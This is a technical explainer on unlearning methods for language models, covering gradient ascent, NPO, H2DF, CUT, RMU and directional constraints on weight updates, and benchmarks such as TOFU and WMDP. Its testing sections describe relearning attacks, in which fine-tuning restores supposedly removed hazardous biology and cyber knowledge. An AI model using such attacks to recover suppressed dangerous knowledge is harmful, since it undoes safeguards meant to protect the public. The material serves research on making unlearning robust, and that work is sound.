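# Directional gradient updates for unlearning in language models

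## How a direction in activation space can constrain a weight update

Machine unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a language model, that knowledge might be personal data, copyrighted text or facts useful for building a weapon. The ideal result, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), is the model you would get by deleting the documents that contain this knowledge and retraining on the rest. But retraining a large model costs too much, and outside auditors rarely have the training data. The survey therefore states a goal that does not mention retraining, which is that the unlearned model should no longer memorise the targeted content and should preserve everything else.

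Unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents what the model must keep. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error). The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, instead raises the loss on the forget set, without restricting how the weights change. Much of that change also harms knowledge that nobody wanted to remove, which researchers call disruption. Several newer methods try to limit disruption by picking a direction among the model's internal vectors and using it to constrain the weight updates. The form of the gradient in a single layer determines what such a constraint can do.

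### The gradient of one layer for one token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works on a vector of numbers for each token. The vector that a layer receives or produces for one token is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token also has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers carry information between tokens. The other layers, called MLPs, process each token separately, using weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Some unlearning methods update only these matrices. Sondej and Yang (2025) do so in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* because they consider MLPs to be where a model stores its knowledge.

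An activation direction is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to represent a concept, or a contrast between two sets of text. Sondej and Yang tried zeroing single entries of the vector instead of using a direction, but found this too coarse because one entry can help encode several things, some relevant to the unlearning and some not.

Take one weight matrix $W$. For one token it receives the activation $a$ and produces $y = Wa$. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out gradients from the loss backwards through the network, delivers to this layer the output gradient $g = \partial L/\partial y$, whose entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the output $y_i$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $a_j$ and contributes to $y_i$ alone, so the chain rule gives

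$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,a_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,a^{\top}.$$

The weight gradient for a single token is the outer product of the output gradient and the input activation. These gradients add up over all the tokens in a batch of text.

A step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by $\Delta W = \eta\, g\,a^{\top}$, where $g$ and $a$ come from a token of the forget set. Now feed some other activation $a'$ through the changed layer. Its output shifts by

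$$\Delta W\,a' = \eta\,(a\cdot a')\,g.$$

The update changes the layer's output for an input $a'$ in proportion to the dot product $a\cdot a'$, and $g$ sets the direction of that change. Removing a direction $u$ from $a$ before forming the outer product therefore leaves the output unchanged for any input that lies along $u$. Removing a direction $w$ from $g$ leaves the output's component along $w$ unchanged for every input.

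A shift in the output does harm only if some loss depends on it. Let another token have input $a'$, output gradient $g'$ and loss $L'$. To first order, the step changes $L'$ by $\eta$ times the inner product of the two weight gradients, and this inner product splits into two factors:

$$\delta L' \approx \eta \sum_{i,j} g'_i a'_j\, g_i a_j = \eta\,(g\cdot g')(a\cdot a').$$

A step that disturbs one fact also disturbs others with similar activations, unless their output gradients differ. If the two facts' output gradients $g$ and $g'$ are orthogonal, the second fact's loss does not change to first order, even though the layer's output does. If their dot product is negative, the step lowers the second fact's loss.

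In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) computed the weight gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and compared it with the gradients for other facts. The cosine similarity with "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84%. It was about 50% for German and Spanish translations of the original sentence, and weak for Russian and Portuguese ones. Facts of another type, such as "water contains hydrogen", overlapped by only 7–10%. Much of the gradient therefore reflects the sentence's template and surface tokens. In the earlier paper, Sondej and Yang describe the same 84% as how strongly unlearning Paris also unlearns Madrid, which goes slightly beyond what was measured. The comparison takes one forward and one backward pass and involves no unlearning, and a cosine equals a relative effect on the loss only when the two gradients have the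 same length. For a single token in a single layer, the cosine between weight gradients is the product of the cosine between activations and the cosine between output gradients, so an overlap of 84% requires both to be at least that high.

### A worked example

Suppose a forget token has the activation $a = (3, 1)$ and a retain token has $a' = (3, 0)$. The first coordinate might represent a general feature, such as "this sentence is about viruses", and the second the particular fact to remove. The shared direction is $u = (1, 0)$. If we leave out $\eta$ and $g$, the strength of an update's effect on an input is the dot product of that input with the activation used to compute the update.

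| Activation that forms the update | Strength on forget input (3, 1) | Strength on retain input (3, 0) | Retain strength once the step is rescaled to give 10 on the forget input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation, (3, 1) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| With $u$ removed, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Along $u$ alone, (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The full update affects the retain token almost as much as the forget token. Removing $u$ from the update leaves the retain token unaffected. Confining the update to $u$ is worse than having no constraint, because the two tokens are then indistinguishable. Whether a constraint helps or hurts therefore depends on the direction. This also applies to DOGE, a method that amplifies one direction during training, so that direction must be more characteristic of the forget set than of everything else.

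Removing a shared direction also weakens the unlearning step, and this is why the second row has a 1. Most of the forget token's activation lay along $u$, so the filtered step is ten times weaker and needs a learning rate ten times larger to have the same effect. Sondej and Yang rescale every unlearning update to a fixed norm, which automatically makes up part of the difference. In the example, removing $u$ shortens the activation from $\sqrt{10}$ to 1, so rescaling to the norm of the full update makes the filtered step about 3.2 times larger. The norm would have to be set higher to make up the rest.

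Enlarging the step also enlarges the update's remaining effect on retained text. On a retain token with activation $(3, 0.2)$, the full update acts with strength 9.2. Removing $u$ reduces this to 0.2, and the tenfold increase raises it to 2, which is still well below 9.2. But on a retain token at $(0, 3)$, which makes heavy use of the coordinate set aside for forgetting, the full update acts with strength 3 and the filtered and enlarged update with strength 30. Removing a shared direction therefore helps only if the retained text is weak in the directions that remain, which has to be measured because algebra can't guarantee it.

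### How researchers compute the directions

The difference-of-means direction needs two sets of text. Average the activations at some layer over the forget set to get $\mu_F$, do the same over the retain set to get $\mu_R$, subtract, and scale to unit length:

$$d = \frac{\mu_F - \mu_R}{\lVert \mu_F - \mu_R \rVert}.$$

In the worked example this gives $(0, 1)$. The shared coordinate cancels, so an update confined to $d$ is the same as an update with no component along $u$. The two sets can also be single prompts instead of corpora. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) uses one prompt that addresses the model as a novice in a topic such as bioterrorism and another that addresses it as an expert, then subtracts the expert activation from the novice activation to get a vector for the absence of knowledge.

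Principal components describe a single set of vectors. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from the activations $a_1,\dots,a_N$, form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(a_t-\mu)(a_t-\mu)^{\top},$$

and take its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order of their eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector, so $v_1$ is the direction along which the activations vary most. With the first $k$ components, the matrix $P = \sum_{i\le k} v_i v_i^{\top}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in their span, and $I - P$ removes that part. The same recipe works on output gradients.

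A component that takes the same value on every token, like the coordinate 3 in the worked example, has no variance, so the eigenvectors can miss it entirely. Sondej and Yang therefore also remove the mean direction, as a sort of zeroth component.

Measurements by Sondej and colleagues suggest that a difference-of-means direction is not specific to the forget set in language models, although it is in two dimensions. On three models of one to eight billion parameters, they subtracted the mean retain activation from the mean forget activation, for biology and for cybersecurity text, and compared the result with the principal components of the forget set. Its average cosine with the ten highest-variance components was between 22 and 75 times its average cosine with the ten lowest-variance components. The retain set largely shares the high-variance components. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for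 example, the top 50 forget components also account for 36% of the variance of the retain activations. A vector that separates two bodies of text on average can thus lie mostly along directions in which both vary. The ratios don't show how large the cosines are in absolute terms, so part of the difference may well be more specific to the forget set.

### Four places where a direction can enter

A direction can enter training first of all as a *target in the loss*. Li and colleagues do this in a method they call CUT. At a chosen layer, they push the activation of the model in training, $h(x)$, towards the activation of a frozen copy plus a multiple of the control vector $v$:

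$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h(x) - (h_{\text{frozen}}(x) + c\,v)\rVert^2 .$$

At the first step the two copies agree, so the gradient with respect to $h$ is $-2c\,v$, and a matrix that writes into the residual stream at that layer changes by $2\eta c\, v\,a^{\top}$. The direction $v$ fixes the output side of this update, but the input side is the whole activation $a$, including the parts that forget and retain tokens share, so the update also pushes retain tokens that resemble forget tokens along $v$. CUT adds a second loss that penalises changes in the activations of retain text. This penalty has zero gradient while the copies agree, so it acts only after the activations have drifted.

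The second option is a *projection in the forward pass*. Here the model itself runs with altered activations: at some layer, training replaces the residual stream $h$ by $\tilde h = Ph$, where $P$ might be $I - uu^{\top}$. By the chain rule the gradient going back through this point is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = P^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde h} = P\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde h},$$

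where the last step holds because $P$ is symmetric. One projection therefore does two things. A matrix that reads the stream just after it receives inputs without $u$ (apart from the normalisation that transformers apply before most layers), and a matrix that writes into the stream just before it receives output gradients without $u$. Neither can change in ways that involve $u$ at that point. The argument covers any symmetric matrix, for instance $I + \beta uu^{\top}$, which magnifies the component along $u$ in both passes. Later layers can write $u$ back into the stream, however, so the restriction weakens with distance unless the projection recurs at every layer. The loss also changes its meaning, since it now scores a model that has to manage without $u$.

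A *filter on the activations and output gradients* leaves the forward pass alone. The model computes its loss and its gradients as usual, and only at the moment of forming the weight update do $a$ and $g$ lose their components along the chosen directions. CIR works this way. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the matrices that remove the unwanted input and output directions. Then

$$\sum_t (Qg_t)(Pa_t)^{\top} = Q\Big(\sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}\Big)P,$$

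so one can just as well filter the rows and columns of the finished weight gradient, and RepSelect, which confines updates to directions of low variance, takes this shortcut. For any direction $v$ that $P$ removes, $Pv = 0$, hence $\Delta W\,v = 0$. An input along $v$ produces the same output after the update as before it. This holds exactly and for steps of any size, but it holds layer by layer. If an earlier layer has changed, the inputs arriving at this one may have changed too.

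Finally, researchers can apply a *projection to the whole weight gradient*. The direction now lives in the space of weights, and the usual choice is the gradient of the retain loss. With $G_F$ and $G_R$ for the gradients on forget and retain text,

$$G_F' = G_F - \frac{\langle G_F, G_R\rangle}{\langle G_R, G_R\rangle}\,G_R .$$

A step along $G_F'$ leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. The technique comes from continual learning, where A-GEM uses it to keep new training from erasing old skills. The guarantee covers only small steps and the retain examples used to compute $G_R$. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the formula removes one of the update's 16 million dimensions, whereas removing a single direction $u$ from the input activations removes the 4,000 dimensions spanned by matrices of the form $w u^{\top}$.

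An experiment by Sondej and Yang bears on whether to filter vectors or weights. They make a model unlearn the capital of France, use the capital of Italy as a control to find which parts of the update do damage, mask those parts, and measure how much the update still disrupts recall of the capital of Spain. Disruption is 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact when they mask individual weights, and 5% when they mask whole rows and columns, which amounts to deleting entries of $g$ and $a$. Their explanation, which fits the outer-product form, is that the damage appears as stripes across the matrix and the exact weights within a stripe vary from one fact to the next. The result is only indirect evidence against A-GEM-style projection, because both conditions use masks rather than the formula above, and the experiment covers one weight matrix and one family of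 facts.

The choice of direction is separate from the choice of whether to apply it through the gradient or the loss. *RepSelect* keeps weight updates away from the dominant components by filtering the gradient. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) pursues the same aim with a loss that suppresses the dominant components of the representation, so that optimisation has to work on the minor ones.

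### The tests

An unlearning method has to make a model forget the targeted knowledge and keep the rest. It is easy to do only one of these. For example, a model that produces gibberish has forgotten the targeted knowledge, but it has also lost everything else.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on fictitious authors, so models cannot have learned anything about them in earlier training. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors. Models are fine-tuned on all the pairs and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors while retaining the rest. The retrained ideal can also be produced by fine-tuning the same base model without the authors to be forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

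TOFU reports two measures, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores between 0 and 1, from three metrics on each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. Higher is better, and the natural reference is the value before unlearning. One very low score sharply reduces the harmonic mean. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. Maini and colleagues use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model that never saw the forget authors, and report the p-value. A low p-value means the two models are easy to tell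 apart. Unlearning counts as successful when the p-value is above 0.05, the customary threshold, because the test then no longer separates them. P-values from different forget sets are not directly comparable, because the sets range from 40 to 400 questions and a test on 40 misses differences that one on 400 would detect.

Li and colleagues' WMDP benchmark tests knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary training. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. The first version had 4,157 questions. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 and replaces the CUT method with RMU. The questions are not used for unlearning. For biology, the forget set is a corpus of research papers on the same topics. The target score is 25%, the same as guessing. A score far below 25% would be suspicious,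 because a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge in many subjects, is used to check that the model keeps its other abilities. Guessing again gives 25%, and a good score is whatever the model had before unlearning. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions of WMDP and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. These overall results are close to the goal, but accuracy dropped steeply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest to the forget set. Absolute MMLU scores also depend on how the test is run. Sondej and colleagues report 64.0% for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B in one experiment and 71.3% in another, so differences in score are meaningful mainly within one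 set-up.

All of these scores describe the model just after unlearning, and a model can fail to give an answer that its weights still hold. In a relearning test, the tester checks for such knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model on more text and then measuring the forgotten knowledge again. Sondej and Yang use a design from Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in which the fine-tuning text covers the same field but leaves out the tested facts. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. Any knowledge of the tested facts that returns can hardly have come from the new text, so it must have survived in the weights. *RepSelect* checks this reasoning on the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, with the facts split into halves. The same fine-tuning raised the model's probability of the correct biology answers only from 16.0% to 16.8%, so it learned almost nothing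 about the tested facts from the fine-tuning text. A good result is a score that stays where unlearning left it, at chance on multiple-choice questions or far below the unmodified model's score on answer probabilities. Sondej and colleagues record the worst score over ten passes through the fine-tuning text, since an attacker would stop when the model had recovered the most knowledge.

Comparisons between unlearning methods are fair only when the methods disrupt the model equally, because a method allowed to do more damage can usually remove more knowledge. *RepSelect* therefore stops every method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text have changed by a fixed amount. It also leaves out the TOFU benchmark, which has no relearning test. Sondej and colleagues argue that adding one would provide little evidence, since knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove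 permanently than knowledge from the model's original training.

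## Gradient ascent on the forget set without a constraint

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training on the forget set with the sign reversed. Jang and colleagues had applied it to language models by 2022, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The forget loss and the update are

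$$L_F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta).$$

A small gradient ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the forget loss $L_F$ by about $\eta\lVert\nabla_\theta L_F\rVert^2$, and to first order no other step of the same length raises it more. The step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the forget loss, regardless of how that weight affects the model's other outputs.

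The model's last layer gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_v$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p_y - 1$ for the correct token $y$ and $p_v$ for any other token. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the correct logit down with strength $1-p_y$ and every other logit up with strength $p_v$. The downward push gets stronger as the correct token becomes less likely. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the push on its logit has strength 0.1, but once the probability has dropped to 0.01, the strength is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1.

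Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the usual justification for gradient ascent, which is that raising the loss on the forget set approximately reverts the training that lowered it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, objects that ascent is not the inverse of the original training. Training took many steps, each from different weights, with the forget examples mixed with other data, whereas ascent uses only the gradient at the weights where training ended.

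### Why the loss runs away

The loss $-\log p$ has no upper bound. It is 4.6 when the correct token has a probability of 1%, 13.8 at one in a million and 27.6 at one in a trillion. A user would never notice the difference between the last two probabilities, but the loss doubles. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can keep raising the loss either by lowering the correct token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens.

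Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier to show how fast gradient ascent moves the weights. Once the classifier has unlearned an example, the gradient for that example is approximately the input vector, so it doesn't shrink as training continues. Each step moves the weights by about the same amount, and their distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues observed what they called catastrophic collapse when they tested gradient ascent on the TOFU benchmark with Llama-2-7B-chat. Model utility quickly dropped to zero and the model began to produce gibberish. When they unlearned 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. Forget quality falls along with utility because it compares the unlearned model to a retrained model, which doesn't write gibberish. With 5% or 10% of the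 fictitious authors, gradient ascent never reached the 0.05 threshold for successful forgetting. Stopping early would limit the damage, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

The collapse can be very fast. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to a 1B-parameter Llama model that had already been through another unlearning method. The loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. If that is an average per token, the model did far worse than a uniform guess over Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 11.8, and it must have been putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

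### Adding a retain loss or letting the push fade

Gradient difference, which Sondej and Yang credit to a 2022 paper by Liu, Liu and Stone, adds ordinary training on the retain set. With $L_R$ for the loss on retain text and $\lambda$ for its weight, it minimises

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L_F - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_R\big).$$

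The second term repairs some of the damage but can't make the objective stable. $L_R$ cannot fall below zero, while $L_F$ can grow without bound, so the sum still has no minimum. The retain gradient also corrects only damage that appears on the retain examples in the batch.

Results with gradient difference are mixed. In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) unlearned ten TOFU authors from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with three random seeds. The average loss on retained questions rose from about 1.00 to 1.30 with gradient ascent and to 1.16 with gradient difference, though gradient difference also forgot slightly less. Gradient ascent also varied nearly four times as much between seeds. But in Zhang and colleagues' TOFU runs, gradient difference collapsed much as plain ascent did. Sondej and Yang found that gradient difference struggled to prevent damage on Wikipedia text, and often even on retain text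 held out for evaluation.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forget term instead. They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected answer. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model before unlearning, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

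Its gradient is the gradient ascent term for each example, multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models give the same probabilities and $W=1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer's probability falls below its original value, $W$ falls towards zero. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. A hundredfold drop in probability reduces $W$ to 0.02 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$. In the limit $\beta \to 0$, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

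Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to $\log t$ under NPO, which still diverges but exponentially more slowly. The theorem covers logistic regression with nearly orthogonal forget inputs and plain gradient descent. Their language-model runs used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so shrinking all the gradients evenly doesn't shrink the steps in proportion. In those runs, the weights NPO gives to examples probably helped largely by changing the balance between examples, and between forgetting and retention.

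The experimental gains were large for 2024. When forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors, only NPO-based methods passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed it and kept most of the model's utility. After tuning the weight on the retain loss, Zhang and colleagues could make the model forget 90% of the authors. NPO's advantage over gradient ascent seems to depend on how far training goes. In a single-seed comparison by Yao, both methods ended with a forget loss of about 1.56 and a retain loss of about 1.28, perhaps because $W$ had barely moved from 1.

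If the forget gradient fades during training, unlearning may also stop too soon. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3, using TOFU. They measured the gap in log-probability between the correct token and the most likely alternative, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations, the gap stayed above that of a model retrained without the forget set. For NPO on the 1B model it was −2.0, against −4.0 for the retrained model. Fine-tuning on twenty forget questions then restored much of the remaining forgotten material. Yin and colleagues argue that once the forget gradient vanishes, the retain loss determines where training settles. That can't be the whole explanation, because the forget gradient in gradient difference doesn't fade this way, yet the gap still stayed above the retrained model's at two of the three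 sizes. At the third size, the gap fell below the retrained model's only because the method destroyed the model's general utility.

### Spill-over onto other facts

Neither a retain loss nor a fading weight changes the direction of a forget example's gradient, and that direction overlaps with the gradients of other facts, as it did for Paris and Madrid. Sondej and Yang's figures show the extent of this overlap across a wider range of sentences.

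| Fact or sentence compared with the Paris fact | Cosine similarity of the updates |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Napoleon was French (two wordings) | 10–12% |
| Chemical facts, such as that salt contains sodium | 7–10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

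An English sentence with the same wording but a different fact overlaps with the original about five times as much as a Russian sentence stating the same fact. The Portuguese sentence hardly overlaps at all, even though it also ends in "Paris". So gradient ascent on the English sentence is likely to damage the fact about Madrid while leaving other ways of recalling Paris largely intact. Sondej and Yang conclude that unlearning would have to cover other languages as well.

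These gradient overlaps don't measure how much a model forgets. An experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, comes closer. They invented 12 people with 10 attributes each and wrote two question-answer pairs per attribute, one stating the target fact and one stating a logically related fact, such as a diagnosis and its treatment. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on all the pairs, they ran gradient ascent on the target facts alone. The model's answers about the related facts also got worse, although the decline levelled off towards the end of the ten epochs. Some of the decline could be general damage, since the comparison doesn't include unrelated facts about the same people.

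Wang and colleagues welcome this spill-over, because a model that retains the fact that John injects insulin can still infer that he has diabetes. Their method extends the unlearning update further in the same direction so that related facts fade too. Whether an overlap is harmful therefore depends on which facts it affects, and gradient ascent cannot distinguish related facts that should fade, such as John's insulin injections, from unrelated facts that should remain, such as those about Madrid.

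### Repairs that change the strength or target of the push

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the forget gradient's direction free and control how hard, or how far, training pushes along it. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" texts, which are either similar in meaning but harmless or simply safe replies like "I don't know". A smoothing rate $r$ sets the mixture. Going by the label weights they give, training minimises

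$$-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\right)L_F \;-\; \frac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} L_k ,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on the $k$-th normal text. Setting $r=0$ gives plain gradient ascent. A negative $r$ trains the model on the normal texts, which amounts to gradient difference with a retain set tailored to each forget example. (Some of the paper's other equations use the opposite sign for $r$, but most of its best results come from negative values.)

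The gains from smoothing vary across models and benchmarks. When unlearning 1% of the TOFU authors, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Phi-1.5B, but on Llama-2-7B it stayed at 0.007. With normal texts written by GPT-4o-mini instead of selected from the retain set, Llama-2-7B reached 0.27 and Phi-1.5B dropped to 0.007. Pang and colleagues also unlearned passages from a Harry Potter novel and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 9.0 before unlearning, 47.3 after gradient ascent and 11.5 with the best smoothing rate. On OPT-2.7B, it rose from 15.6 to about $10^{71}$ after gradient ascent and to 670,000 with the best smoothing rate, but only to 16.2 with ordinary gradient difference. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, the score for retained knowledge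 was 55.2 for the original model, 0 after gradient ascent and 1.9 with smoothing.

Another option is to stop the push at a target. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning how evenly they spread over the vocabulary, and the gradient is zero once the entropy reaches a set level. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) replaces ascent with descent, whose loss cannot go below zero. Yin and colleagues add a term that keeps pushing until the correct token's log-probability gap reaches the retrained model's level. Across their fourteen methods on the 1B model, this reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones after the twenty-question attack from 0.41 to 0.18, but it also lowered TOFU utility from 0.27 to 0.11.

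Yao's H2DF sets a target range for the loss of each forget example. The range comes from the losses of comparable texts that were not in the training data, so the aim is for forgotten text to look like text the model never saw. Let $s$ be the example's average loss per token, and $a$ and $b$ the ends of the range. The strength of the upward push is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{a-s}{\tau}\right) - \gamma\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-b}{\tau}\right),$$

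where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $\tau$ sets how sharp the edges are, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the downward push above the range. Take Yao's illustrative example, a memorised answer with a starting loss of 0.4 and a target range of 1.4 to 2.2. With $\tau = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and with NPO at $\beta = 0.1$ on a 20-token answer for comparison, the multipliers on the forget gradient are as follows.

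| Loss per token | Gradient ascent | NPO | H2DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

On TOFU, Yao used only the lower target. Over three seeds, the forget loss averaged 1.53 and the retain loss 1.17. These losses were close to those of gradient difference and varied between seeds about a quarter as much as those of gradient ascent. But that version also trained on retain data at every tenth step, so the results may not be due to the target alone.

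The MUSE-News experiment is cleaner in this respect because its main H2DF run used both targets and no retain data. In an ablation at step 40, the upper target reduced the share of examples above the range from 47% to 30%. Hitting the range is still difficult, since only 13% of the forget examples were inside it in the main run, and with another seed 93% were below it at the selected checkpoint.

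Subtracting the original model's losses from Yao's MUSE-News results gives the increase in loss from each method's forgetting. SimNPO is a variant of NPO without the reference model.

| Method | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss | Retain rise per unit of forget rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.29 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| NPO | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| Gradient difference | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
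| SimNPO | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| H2DF | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

H2DF does less damage than gradient ascent mostly because it forgets less. The ratio of forgetting to damage barely improves, and for every method the retain loss rises nearly as much as the forget loss. This result comes from one seed on one benchmark, where the forget and retain sets are both news articles and probably share a great deal, but it is consistent with the algebra. Multiplying an example's gradient by 0.1 shortens the step but doesn't change its cosine with any other gradient. A smaller step on Paris still has an 84% overlap with Madrid. These repairs can stop the loss from diverging, but they don't separate the forget set from the representations it shares with other text. Sondej and colleagues find that gradient difference and NPO concentrate their updates in those shared directions.

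## Training activations toward a fixed vector: RMU and LUNAR

RMU and LUNAR act on the model's activations, whereas gradient ascent and the repairs to it act on output probabilities. Both methods train the model so that forget text produces a chosen vector at a layer partway through the network, while other text produces the same activations there as before. The vector's direction appears only in the loss, and nothing besides the loss restricts how the trained weights may change.

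### The RMU loss

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method, ranks it among the most widely used unlearning methods. Li and colleagues draw a vector $u$ with random entries between 0 and 1, scale it to unit length and keep it for the whole of training. Write $h(t)$ for the activation of token $t$ at the chosen layer and $h_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

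$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{forget}}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\lVert h(t) - h_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the activation of every forget token to the same point, $cu$. The second keeps the activations of retain tokens where they were. The number $c$ sets how far $cu$ lies from the origin, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

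Li and colleagues want $cu$ to be long because, in their experiments, later layers seemed unable to process forget text once its activations in an earlier layer had grown large. A plausible reason is that later layers normalise their input, rescaling it to a standard size, so once $cu$ is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, they receive almost the same vector for every forget token.

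Take a matrix that writes into the residual stream at the chosen layer and receives the input $a$ on some forget token. The first training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by

$$\Delta W = 2\eta\,(c\,u - h_{\text{frozen}})\,a^{\top}.$$

The output side of this update combines a push along $u$ with a push that cancels the existing activation. If that activation is roughly orthogonal to $u$, the cosine between the combined push and $u$ is $c/\sqrt{c^2+\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2}$. This is 0.71 when $c$ equals the activation's norm and 0.95 when $c$ is three times the norm.

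The input side is the whole activation $a$, as in CUT and gradient ascent. In the worked example, the first step therefore moves the retain token's output nine-tenths as far as the forget token's. The retain term pulls it back only afterwards.

RMU fixes the problem that gradient ascent's loss can grow without limit. RMU's forget term can't fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to the activations shrinks in proportion to their remaining distance from $cu$.

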